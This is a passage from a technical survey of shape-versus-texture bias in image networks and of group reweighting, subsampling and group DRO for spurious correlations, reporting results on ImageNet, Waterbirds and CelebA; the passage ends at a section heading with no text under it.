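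Their measurements support this. On ImageNet, the method raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 77.1% to 77.7% without lowering its shape bias. A linear classifier trained on the network's features also became better at recognising textures, and did best at the swap probability that also gave the best ImageNet accuracy. The Shape-ResNet of Geirhos and colleagues, by contrast, did slightly worse on this texture test than an ordinary network (88.7% against 89.2%). Permuted AdaIN also raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of 50,000 drawings of the ImageNet classes, from 24.5% to 26.0%, so a network can evidently get better at recognising drawings without giving up texture.

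The mean corruption error on ImageNet-C fell from 76.7 to 72.8, with gains on all 15 corruptions. The baseline's mean error and its scores on individual corruptions match those that Geirhos and colleagues published for a standard pretrained ResNet-50. If Nuriel and colleagues took their baseline figures from there, some of the gain may come from their own 300-epoch training schedule rather than the method. Their explanation of why some corruptions improved more than others is doubtful. They expected pixelation to be among those that improved least, because it alters fine detail and preserves global statistics, but its error fell the most, from 77 to 66.

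### Colour, noise, blur and cropping

The simplest augmentations need neither style transfer nor changes to the network. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith first tested whether CNNs have trouble learning shape. They trained networks on images with conflicting cues, such as a large letter made of small copies of another letter, and used either the large or the small letter as the label. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. This suggested that texture bias comes from the training data, so they looked at the usual ways of preparing ImageNet photographs.

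The standard preparation cuts a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the photograph and resizes it to the input size. A small crop of a cat may contain plenty of fur but no complete outline. Replacing random crops with a fixed crop from the centre raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, and also raised the shape bias of three other CNNs. But it reduced the ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%, because random cropping also protects a network from memorising its training images.

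Next they kept the random crops and altered the appearance of half the images. Gaussian noise raised shape bias most, to 30.7%, followed by colour distortion (25.8%) and blur (25.2%). Rotating images by multiples of 90 degrees had no effect. The effects added up when they combined augmentations, as the following table shows. Each row keeps everything from the rows above it, and the three columns on the right give top-1 accuracy:

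| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | SIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% | 7.7% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% | 9.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% | 11.1% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% | 12.6% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| + altering 75% of images | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% | 15.1% |
| + three times as many epochs | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% | 14.9% |

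The last network classified more hybrids by shape than by texture, although it had not trained on any stylised images. The share it classified by shape rose from 11.7% to 38.3%, while the share it classified by texture fell from 48.4% to 23.3%. Kim and colleagues object that a network's score on this measure can rise merely because the network has become worse at recognising textures, but this network also classified more hybrids by shape than before.

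Most of the practical benefit came from the early steps, though. Colour distortion alone added 5.7 points on sketches without lowering ImageNet accuracy. The last three steps raised shape bias from 36% to 62% and lowered ImageNet accuracy by almost 5 points, but accuracy on sketches hardly changed. Drawings usually lack natural colours, so a network that depends less on colour may recognise them better whatever its shape bias. Someone who wants a classifier to recognise drawings would do well to stop after the third or fourth row.

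Accuracy on SIN doubled but stayed low. Even the best of these networks reached a top-five accuracy of only 29% on SIN, compared with 79% for the network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on SIN. The training recipes differ, but hardly enough to explain the 50-point gap. Simple augmentations can therefore give a network a high shape bias without making it accurate on repainted images.

### Keeping texture as a cue

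Pushing a network towards shape can hurt performance when texture distinguishes the classes. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared a standard ResNeXt-50 with a version whose filters sample more widely spaced pixels, which makes it more shape-biased. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, then only their final layers were trained on each of six small datasets. The shape-biased network did better on sketches (57.6% against 54.5%) and silhouettes (95.0% against 92.9%), but much worse on dog breeds (45.0% against 71.5%).

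Sawada and colleagues propose a test for deciding in advance which network to use. They smooth away an image's fine detail and measure how similar the result is to the original, with 1 meaning identical. Sketches scored 0.999 and dogs 0.699, and the researchers recommend a shape-biased network only above about 0.8. The measure is less reliable than these two cases suggest. A dataset containing only textures scored 0.709, almost as low as the dogs, yet the two networks were equally accurate on it. The shape-biased network may have difficulty with the dogs because the breeds have similar outlines, which smoothing does not measure. The experiment also changed the architecture and used no stylised images, so it shows that a shape preference can reduce accuracy, but not how much a dataset can be stylised before accuracy suffers.

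Shape-texture debiased training, a method that Li and colleagues introduced in 2021, tries to avoid the cost by keeping texture useful. It makes hybrids during training from two labelled images, one for the shape and one for the texture. As Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues (2022), in *BiasBed*, describe it, the target for such a hybrid is a linear mix of the two labels:

target = w · y_shape + (1 − w) · y_texture

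With w = 0.8, a cat with elephant skin would have the target 80% "cat" and 20% "elephant". Under the usual loss, this is equivalent to weighting two separate losses:

loss = −w · log p(cat) − (1 − w) · log p(elephant)

The network therefore has to recognise both cues to do well. With w = 1 the target is the shape label alone, as in SIN, and with w = 0 it is the texture label alone. The styles in SIN come from paintings, which belong to none of the classes, so they have no texture label to keep. MixStyle and permuted AdaIN borrow style from labelled images but discard the second label. The mixed label fits the finding of Kim and colleagues that more accurate versions of ResNet-50 were more sensitive to both cues. It doesn't suit a dataset where the texture is spurious, because it would reward the network for using that texture.

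Kalischek and colleagues tested this method, training on SIN, style-agnostic networks, permuted AdaIN and two other methods under a single protocol. The test sets included SIN, cue-conflict hybrids, edge drawings, sketches and silhouettes. None of the methods beat ordinary training by a statistically significant margin. Accuracy on these images varied widely between runs of the same method, and even between epochs of a single run that performed equally well on ordinary validation images. Gains reported in papers that use only one run, or do not explain how the final epoch was chosen, may therefore be due to chance.

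This is a strong reason to doubt small gains, but it doesn't show that the methods have no effect. The significance test ranks the methods on each dataset and compares their average ranks, without accounting for the size of the differences. With only a few datasets, a method that does much better on some and slightly worse on others can easily fail the test.

### Stylising part of an image

Researchers can also choose how much of an image to stylise. Some of the most detailed recent evidence on this comes from semantic segmentation, and may not carry over to classification. Segmentation studies usually report the mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, this score divides the area where the prediction and the correct mask overlap by the total area that either covers, then averages over the classes.

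The experiments in *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* divide each training image into irregular cells and use AdaIN to repaint each cell in the style of a different painting. Texture then changes abruptly at borders that have nothing to do with the objects. A further setting determines what share of the cells to repaint. The table gives results for DeepLabV3+, a CNN, trained from scratch on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset with 16 cells per image. The shape score runs from 0 to 1 and compares performance on images without fine texture with performance on shuffled patches:

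| Share of cells repainted | mIoU on ordinary images | Shape score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4 | 0.48 |
| 25% | 71.9 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 71.1 | 0.66 |
| 75% | 66.2 | 0.68 |
| 100% | 63.4 | 0.79 |

Repainting half the cells achieved more than half of the increase in shape score that full repainting did, with less than a third of the loss in mIoU. Full repainting gave the greatest robustness to noise, blur and other distortions. A network trained this way kept 54% of its clean-image mIoU when tested on distorted images, compared with 27% after ordinary training. Its absolute mIoU on distorted images was also higher, at roughly 34 points against 20.

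The number of styles also mattered. With one style for the whole image, the CNN was about as robust as after ordinary training, and it improved with up to 16 cells. SegFormer, a transformer, did best with one or four styles. On PASCAL Context, a more varied collection of photographs, the CNN lost less accuracy with a single style than with several. No setting was best for both architectures and both datasets, so the amount of stylisation needs to be tuned for each task.

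Stillger, Hamscher and colleagues (2026), in *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing*, applied the same cell-by-cell repainting to a harder segmentation problem. They trained networks on computer-generated images and tested them on real near-infrared pictures of car interiors and streets. In most configurations they first used an image generator, adapted to a few dozen real pictures, to make the synthetic images look like near-infrared ones. They report how much of the gap between training on synthetic and on real images each network closed:

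gap closed = (mIoU_augmented − mIoU_synthetic) / (mIoU_real − mIoU_synthetic)

On street scenes, the best version of DeepLabV3+ raised the score from 21.6 to 50.4. Training on real images gave 67.0, so this version closed 63.6% of the gap. On car interiors, the best version closed 28.4%. Across three architectures and both settings, the best versions closed between 20.1% and 63.6%. Both of the best DeepLabV3+ versions repainted a quarter of the cells, after a step that imitates near-infrared images. That step uses real pictures from the target domain, so these figures overstate what stylisation achieves alone.

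Stillger and colleagues conclude that every augmentation improved on synthetic training, but their results include exceptions. Repainting whole car interiors, without the near-infrared step, lowered DeepLabV3+'s mIoU from 32.0 to 29.7, even though it raised the shape score from 0.30 to 0.51. On street scenes, too, a higher shape score did not always mean a better network. DeepLabV3+ had a shape score of 0.37 after training on real images and 0.43 after training on synthetic ones, although its mIoU was three times as high after training on real images. The network trained on synthetic images had learned textures that do not occur in near-infrared pictures, so it did especially badly on the shuffled patches, which raised its shape score.

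## Weighting or subsampling groups that are known

Style transfer and colour distortion don't require a record of which cues each image contains. When every training image has a group label, as in Waterbirds, engineers can leave the images unchanged and reweight or subsample the groups to change how much each one counts in training.

### The calculation on Waterbirds

Reweighting gives each image in group g the weight

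w_g = n / (G · n_g)

where n is the number of training images, G the number of groups and n_g the size of group g. The weight can multiply the image's loss or set how often training samples the image. In the second case, training picks one of the groups with equal probability and then a random image from it. On average the two versions minimise the same quantity. Sagawa and colleagues chose sampling because earlier work had found it more effective.

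Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest by discarding images at random, once, before training starts.

Waterbirds has 4,795 training images in four groups, so the weights in each group must add up to 4,795/4, or about 1,199:

| Group | Images | Weight per image | Images left after subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.34 | 56 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.5 | 56 |
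| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1.1 | 56 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 21.4 | 56 |
| Total | 4,795 | | 224 |

With these weights, a waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. Subsampling keeps less than 5% of the images.

Both methods make background and class independent in the training data. In the original data, waterbirds make up 85% of the birds on water and 1.6% of the birds on land. Reweighting gives waterbirds and landbirds the same total weight on each background, so waterbirds make up 50% of each. Subsampling does the same by keeping 56 birds of each type on each background. Predicting the type of bird from the background is then right only half the time, so a network has to use something else to reach a low loss.

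### Balancing only the classes

Without group labels, engineers can still apply the same formula to the classes. On Waterbirds, this gives every landbird a weight of 0.65 and every waterbird a weight of 2.15. These weights do almost nothing about the shortcut, because 95% of the birds of each type stand on the matching background, and predicting the class from the background is therefore still correct on 95% of the weighted data.

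Class weights do more on CelebA, because its rarest group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class. They raise that group's share of the total weight from 0.9% to 2.9%. The results in *Change is Hard* (2023), a benchmark of 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, fit this difference. Without group labels, sampling the classes equally raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 74.1% on CelebA, but only from 69.1% to 70.0% on Waterbirds.

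In experiments by LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024, *The Group Robustness is in the Details*), class subsampling lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and raised it on CelebA. Waterbirds has 3.3 times as many landbirds as waterbirds. Cutting the landbirds to match the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, while the same procedure on CelebA keeps every blond man.

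LaBonte and colleagues propose a compromise that removes some of the larger class, without making the classes equal in size, and then samples both equally. On Waterbirds, keeping twice as many landbirds as waterbirds gave 81.1%, compared with 79.9% for equal sampling alone. The gain is small for an average of three runs.

### Seven methods under one protocol

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues provide the most useful comparison of these methods. They tested ERM, weighting and subsampling (each by class and by group), group DRO (which concentrates training on the groups with the highest loss) and Just Train Twice (which gives extra weight to examples that a first network misclassifies).

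They used CelebA, Waterbirds and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, a model predicts whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction. In CivilComments, the model predicts whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious attribute is whether the comment mentions an identity such as a religion. The image models were ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet.

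For each method and dataset, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues drew 50 random combinations of learning rate, batch size and other settings, and ran each combination five times. They chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives the resulting worst-group accuracy on the test sets:

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
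|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Class weights | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Class subsampling | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Group weights | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

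The last three methods use group labels in training, and all three beat ERM on every dataset. On the two image datasets, the differences among them are too small to rank them, since each method's results had standard deviations of 1.1 to 3.4 points between runs. Class subsampling fell 3 points below ERM on Waterbirds, as expected, since it discards landbirds on water.

Group DRO beat the other methods by more than 8 points on MultiNLI, the only dataset where one method stood out. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for this dataset. Few of its sentences contain a negation, so a model has to learn other features anyway, and the benefit of removing a mild correlation may not make up for the data that balancing discards or neglects.

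On the image datasets, group weights added only 4.6 points on CelebA and 2.1 on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues had reported much larger gains, from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA and from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds. The reweighted networks did about equally well in both papers, so nearly all of the discrepancy comes from the ERM baselines. A carefully tuned ERM network can evidently achieve most of the gain that the earlier comparison seemed to credit to the weights.

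Tan, Sheng and colleagues provide support from outside these benchmarks. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), they trained text classifiers on documents from two sources. The label was about four times as common in one source as in the other during training, and they reversed this imbalance for testing. Averaged over three datasets, worst-group accuracy was 57% for ERM, 64% when they sampled small groups more often and 65% when they discarded data from large ones. None of the more complex methods they tested, including group DRO, had a higher average.

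### Training time

In experiments by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, group subsampling took a median of 5 minutes per epoch, compared with 19 for class subsampling, 33 for group weights, 39 for ERM, class weights and group DRO, and 74 for Just Train Twice. They recommend trying group subsampling first, partly because it is faster.

Time per epoch can mislead, though, because an epoch on subsampled data covers far fewer images. On Waterbirds, the best subsampling runs lasted about 175 epochs and processed roughly 39,000 images in total, while the best reweighting runs lasted about 3 epochs and processed roughly 14,000. Subsampling did reduce the total on CelebA, where it kept 5,548 of the 162,770 images and needed about 8 epochs, or 45,000 images in all. Group weights needed about 6 epochs of the full dataset, or a million images.

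Reweighting for only a few epochs also resembles subsampling, as Youbi Idrissi and colleagues note. In three epochs on Waterbirds, equal sampling draws about 3,600 images from the 3,498 landbirds on land. Because it draws with replacement, it misses about a third of these landbirds, while it draws each waterbird on land about 64 times.

### Why discarding images can help

Surprisingly, a network trained on 224 images can match one trained on 4,795. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for linear classifiers that separate the training data perfectly. With the usual loss, long training pushes such a classifier towards the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The boundary's position therefore depends on the most extreme examples of each class, and these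 tend to be more extreme in a larger class because it has more examples.

Suppose a single feature is normally distributed in two classes with 3,498 and 56 examples. The most extreme example would typically lie about 3.4 standard deviations from the mean in the large class and about 2.1 in the small one. The boundary runs midway between these two examples, so it sits about 0.67 standard deviations too close to the small class, and new examples of that class fall on the wrong side more often. Cutting the large class to 56 examples removes the shift on average.

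When the classes are equally large but contain groups of different sizes, a similar effect tilts the boundary. This explanation depends on the shape of the feature's distribution. If the feature has fixed upper and lower limits, as in a uniform distribution, both classes reach nearly the same extremes and discarding data makes no difference. The analysis also leaves out the fact that deep networks learn their features during training.

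### Group labels for choosing the model

All seven methods in the comparison relied on group labels in the validation set, even those that trained without them. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues therefore repeated the selection using average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets:

| Method | Selection with group labels | Selection without group labels | Loss in points |
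|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% | 15.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 54.4% | 19.7 |
| Class weights | 76.2% | 63.1% | 13.1 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6% | 45.2% | 24.4 |
| Group weights | 78.4% | 61.2% | 17.2 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 68.4% | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% | 14.9 |

ERM with a labelled validation set (73.5%) did better than every other method did without one. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. This helps anyone with a small labelling budget, because validation sets are usually much smaller than training sets. Waterbirds has 1,199 validation images and CelebA has about 20,000.

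Average accuracy is an especially poor criterion for choosing a model, however, and class labels alone allow a better one. *Change is Hard* found that choosing by average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 15.0 points, averaged over six datasets, compared with choosing by worst-group accuracy itself. Choosing by worst-class accuracy lowered it by only 1.8 points on average, though by 5.0 on CelebA. LaBonte and colleagues likewise found that selecting by worst-class accuracy led to the same class-balancing method as selecting by worst-group accuracy on all three datasets they examined. The large losses in the table therefore overstate how much worst-group accuracy a developer without group labels has to give up.

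### Shifted class frequencies

Balancing the groups also changes how common the classes are. Waterbirds make up 23% of the original training images but half of the balanced data. The change is even larger within each background. If a blurred bird on land looks equally like a waterbird and a landbird, a well-calibrated network trained on the original data would give it a 1.6% probability of being a waterbird, while one trained on balanced data would give it 50%.

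Balancing the groups lowers accuracy if the classifier is later used on the same mix of images as in the original training set. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, group weights lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 95.1% on Waterbirds and from 94.9% to 92.9% on CelebA. The drop on CelebA amounts to some 400 additional errors on its test set of about 20,000 images.

A different formula, from Kamiran and Calders, removes the link between class and attribute without changing the overall class frequencies:

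w = (class size × attribute size) / (n × group size)

Here attribute size is the number of training images with the same attribute, such as a land background. On Waterbirds, the weights are 0.78 for landbirds on land, 5.2 for landbirds on water, 0.27 for waterbirds on water and 14.7 for waterbirds on land. With these weights, waterbirds make up 23% of the data on each background.

Even these weights can cause harm when the link between attribute and class is real. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested them on simulated tabular data about two populations, repeating the simulation 3,000 times. The task was to predict an event, such as an illness. In one condition, the event occurred in 13.5% of the smaller population, which made up 20% of the data, and in 10% of the larger one.

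After reweighting, the model missed 36.8% of cases in the smaller population, up from 30.7%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. When the population with more events was the majority, the share of its cases that the model missed rose by only 2.0 points. The weights pull each population's predicted risk towards the overall rate, which is closer to the larger population's rate, so the smaller population's predictions move further. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so the harm was not visible in that measure.

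The result does not transfer directly to Waterbirds. In the simulation, the smaller population had more events in both the training and test data, and the model received population membership as an input. In the Waterbirds test set, the background no longer predicts the class, so removing the link is right. The case for balancing therefore depends on whether the correlation will persist where the classifier is used, which cannot be determined from the training data.

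### Groups with no examples

Both methods need at least one image in every group. If a group is empty, computing its weight would require dividing by zero, and subsampling every group to the size of the smallest would leave no data. Engineers can then balance only the groups that contain images.

In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) tested group DRO, which also depends on examples from each group. They removed each of the four Waterbirds groups in turn from the training and validation data and left the test set unchanged. Average worst-group accuracy fell from 87.3% with all groups present to 42.3%, no better than ERM's 43.0%. On CelebA, group DRO fell from 91.0% to 67.8%, still well above ERM's 39.0%. Group labels can still help when one group is missing, but much less reliably.

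Their own method handles the missing group by predicting class and background together. Each combination's score has one part for the class and one for the background, so the score for a waterbird on land can combine a waterbird part learned from birds on water with a land part learned from landbirds. After training, the method also corrects for the group's absence. It reached 78.7% on Waterbirds and 81.8% on CelebA. It still requires a background label for each image, and each background and bird type must appear somewhere in training.

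Empty groups become more likely as the number of attributes grows. Two classes and one binary attribute make four groups, but with five binary attributes there are 64. Weighting or subsampling known groups doesn't balance attributes that nobody has identified, except by chance.

### Why texture on ImageNet does not fit

ImageNet has no texture labels from which to compute group weights. The closest substitute is *ImageNet-X* (Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022). Annotators compared each image with three typical images of its class and marked which of 16 factors differed, including texture, pose and background. They labeled all 50,000 validation images but only 12,000 training images, about 1% of the training set.

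Texture differences were among the factors most strongly associated with errors across the models in that study, which suggests that weights for unusual textures might be useful. But a tick means only that the texture is unusual for the class, not whether a cat has the texture of an elephant or of a brick wall. The ticks therefore don't define groups in which different classes share a texture.

Texture also has no short list of possible values. Fur varies continuously in length, colour and pattern, and one photograph can contain several textures. Tan and colleagues describe removing confounding by continuous attributes as an open problem, and note that an attribute with many rare values requires a very large sample. Sorting textures into just 100 types would divide ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 100,000 groups, which would average about a dozen training images each, and many would be empty.

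An algorithm, rather than people, could sort the images by texture. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019) describes this for a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. *RC2020 Report* (2021), a replication study, explains that the procedure computes Gram matrices from a network's early feature maps, much as the slow style-transfer method does, and groups images with similar matrices into nine clusters.

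The original researchers used these clusters to evaluate classifiers, by averaging accuracy over combinations of class and texture cluster. One could also compute weights from the clusters, but nine clusters describe texture only coarsely, and the algorithm can produce different clusters from different starting points. The evaluation also leaves out every combination with ten images or fewer, which would receive the largest weights.

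## Why weights fade in networks that fit every training image

If training continues long after a network fits every image, the advantage that group weights give to rare groups can almost disappear because of the shape of the usual loss.

### A weight shifts the margin by a constant

With two classes, coded as y = −1 and y = +1, a network can output a single number f(x) whose sign is the prediction. The margin of a training example is m = y · f(x). It is positive if the prediction is correct, and it grows as the output moves further from zero. The usual loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), is close to e^(−m) when the margin is large. With this exponential loss, a weight w can move into the exponent:

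w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

Giving an example the weight w is therefore the same as subtracting log w from its margin. For a waterbird on land, with a weight of 21.4, this subtracts 3.1. For a landbird on land, with a weight of 0.34, it adds 1.1. These two adjustments differ by about 4, which matters a great deal when margins are around 2 but hardly at all when they are around 1,000.

If a linear classifier f(x) = θ · x gets every training example right, doubling θ leaves all its predictions unchanged but doubles every margin, which lowers the loss. No finite θ minimises the loss, so gradient descent keeps enlarging θ, and the margins keep growing.

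A case with one feature shows the consequence. Suppose the landbird nearest to the boundary lies at −1 and the nearest waterbird at +1, and the classifier is f(x) = s · (x − b), with its boundary at b. If the waterbird has weight w and the landbird weight 1, the exponential loss for a given scale s is lowest at b = −log w / (2s):

| Scale s | Boundary with w = 1 | Boundary with w = 21.4 |
|---|---|---|
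| 2 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 100 | 0 | −0.015 |

At first the weight pushes the boundary well away from the waterbird, which leaves more room for unfamiliar waterbirds. As the scale grows, the boundary returns to the midpoint. In general, θ approaches the direction of the maximum-margin separator,

θ_MM = argmax over ‖θ‖ = 1 of minᵢ yᵢ (θ · xᵢ)

which contains no weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that gradient descent on separable data approaches this direction whatever the weights, as long as they are positive. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a simple intuition. A weight of 3 is equivalent to including an example three times, and the copies all lie at the same point, so the widest gap between the classes stays where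 it was.

### Weights over a thousand epochs

Byrd and Lipton (2018) had already observed the fading in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*. They trained a small CNN to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, there was no clear relationship between the weights and that number.

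On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted networks agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The comparison favors the first figure, because each weighting's label was a majority vote over nine runs, which cancels some of the random variation. Even so, the weights evidently had little lasting effect. Their effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, so the fading requires only a network that can fit the training set, not classes that are perfectly separable in reality.

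The effect of weights can fade slowly. Engineers usually fine-tune BERT, a language model, for three or four epochs, but with the most extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle. Weights can therefore affect a network trained for the usual number of epochs, even if longer training would remove their effect.

An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of ‖θ‖² to the loss, restored part of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. This fits the margin argument, since the penalty limits parameter growth and dropout does not. Batch normalisation, which standardises the feature maps during training, also preserved some of the effect in a residual network, though Byrd and Lipton could not establish why.

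### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) changes the weights during training according to how well the network does on each group. If L_g(θ) is the average training loss in group g, the objective is

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

or, equivalently,

min over θ of max over q of Σ_g q_g L_g(θ)

where the group weights q_g are non-negative and add up to 1. For a given θ, the maximum puts all the weight on the worst group. An earlier algorithm likewise picked out the worst group at every step, which made training unstable in some settings. Sagawa and colleagues shift the weights gradually instead:

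1. Estimate the current loss L_g of each group.
2. Multiply each q_g by exp(η · L_g), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss Σ_g q_g L_g(θ).

Suppose four groups start with weights of 0.25 and have losses of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 1.5. With η = 0.1, one update raises the last group's weight to 0.27. If the losses stayed the same, ten updates would raise it to 0.53. In practice, that group's loss falls as its weight rises, and the emphasis shifts to other groups. Sagawa and colleagues use a version that estimates the losses from small batches, and an epoch takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training.

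If the loss is a convex function of the parameters, some set of fixed weights leads to the group DRO solution, although finding those weights means solving the group DRO problem first. The loss of a deep network is not convex, and Sagawa and colleagues construct a non-convex example with two data points where no fixed weights work. The group DRO solution has a loss of 0.6 on its worse point, while every choice of fixed weights leads to a loss of 1.0 on one of the two points.

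### Why adaptive weights can fade too

If a network fits every training image, its training loss is close to zero in every group, and so is the largest group loss, which group DRO minimizes. An ERM network at this point is therefore already nearly optimal for group DRO. The group weights also barely change, because each update multiplies a group's weight by exp(η · loss), which is close to 1 when the loss is close to zero.

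Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, turned this into a general result about methods that reweight examples, whether the weights are fixed or change during training. Their argument is easiest to follow for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training images. Each gradient step changes θ by

−η_θ Σᵢ qᵢ (θ · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

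where η_θ is the learning rate. This is always a combination of the training images xᵢ, and the weights qᵢ affect only the proportions. If the images are linearly independent, exactly one θ that is reachable in this way fits every label. All the methods must end there if their training error goes to zero. Zhai and colleagues confirmed this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

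Zhai and colleagues extended the result to very wide, fully connected networks trained with squared loss. With the logistic loss, their proof for wide networks requires an L2 penalty, because the approximation behind it breaks down when the parameters grow without limit. They acknowledge that such wide networks may also behave differently from those used in practice. The more recent *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) covers another type, overparameterised networks whose output quadruples when all their parameters double. In these networks, too, positive weights change the course of training but not the maximum-margin problem that determines where it ends.

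A weak penalty does not stop the weights from fading. Zhai and colleagues show that if a wide network trained with a penalty still reaches a training loss below ε, its outputs differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most O(√ε). For the weights to affect the final network, the penalty has to be strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

### Regularisation on Waterbirds and CelebA

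Sagawa and colleagues had found this in practice. They trained a ResNet-50 with ERM and with group DRO under three conditions: standard settings until convergence, a much stronger L2 penalty, and early stopping after a small, fixed number of epochs. The usual penalty coefficient is 0.0001. The strong one was 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The table gives worst-group test accuracy:

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
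|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, both methods fit at least 99.9% of the training images in every group, and group DRO brought no benefit on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues say the same of Waterbirds, but their figures show a gain of 17 points there. The theory covers only the limit of infinite training, so a real run with batch normalisation can reach a different solution.

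The strong penalty prevents a network from fitting every training image, and under ERM the resulting errors fell on the small groups. On the Waterbirds training set, accuracy on the worst group was 35.7% with ERM and 97.5% with group DRO. On the CelebA training set, it was 40.4% with ERM and 93.4% with group DRO. Most of this advantage carried over to new images because the penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy.

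Regularisation by itself therefore reduced performance on the worst group. It helped only when combined with a method that controls how errors are distributed across groups. This is unsurprising, because ERM does not discourage a shortcut that lowers the average loss. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for linear regression, that relying on a spurious feature can reduce the test loss when the training and test data have the same distribution.

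The loss in average accuracy was moderate. On CelebA, group DRO scored 2.3 points below ERM with the strong penalty and 2.8 points below it with early stopping. On Waterbirds, group DRO was within a point of ERM. For BERT on MultiNLI, the strong penalty brought no improvement, but early stopping did. With early stopping, group DRO reached 77.7% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 66.0% for ERM.

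### Adjusting for group size

Even with a strong penalty, small groups generalise less well. On Waterbirds, the accuracy of the group DRO network was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a term that depends on the group's size n_g:

min over θ of max over g of [L_g(θ) + C / √n_g]

With C = 2, the term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The waterbirds on land therefore count as the worse of these two groups until their loss is about 0.23 lower than that of the landbirds on land. Because the term is constant for each group, it changes only which group receives the weight, not the gradient of that group's loss.

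The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA, but it lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds by 2.9 points. The constant C needs tuning, because too large a value (4 on Waterbirds) favours the small groups and hurts performance on the large ones.

After a wider search over penalties and stopping times, group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, 3.4 and 5.6 points better than fixed group weights. But the advantage on images is uncertain, because Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found no clear difference between the two methods on either dataset.

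### Why discarding images can work when weighting fails

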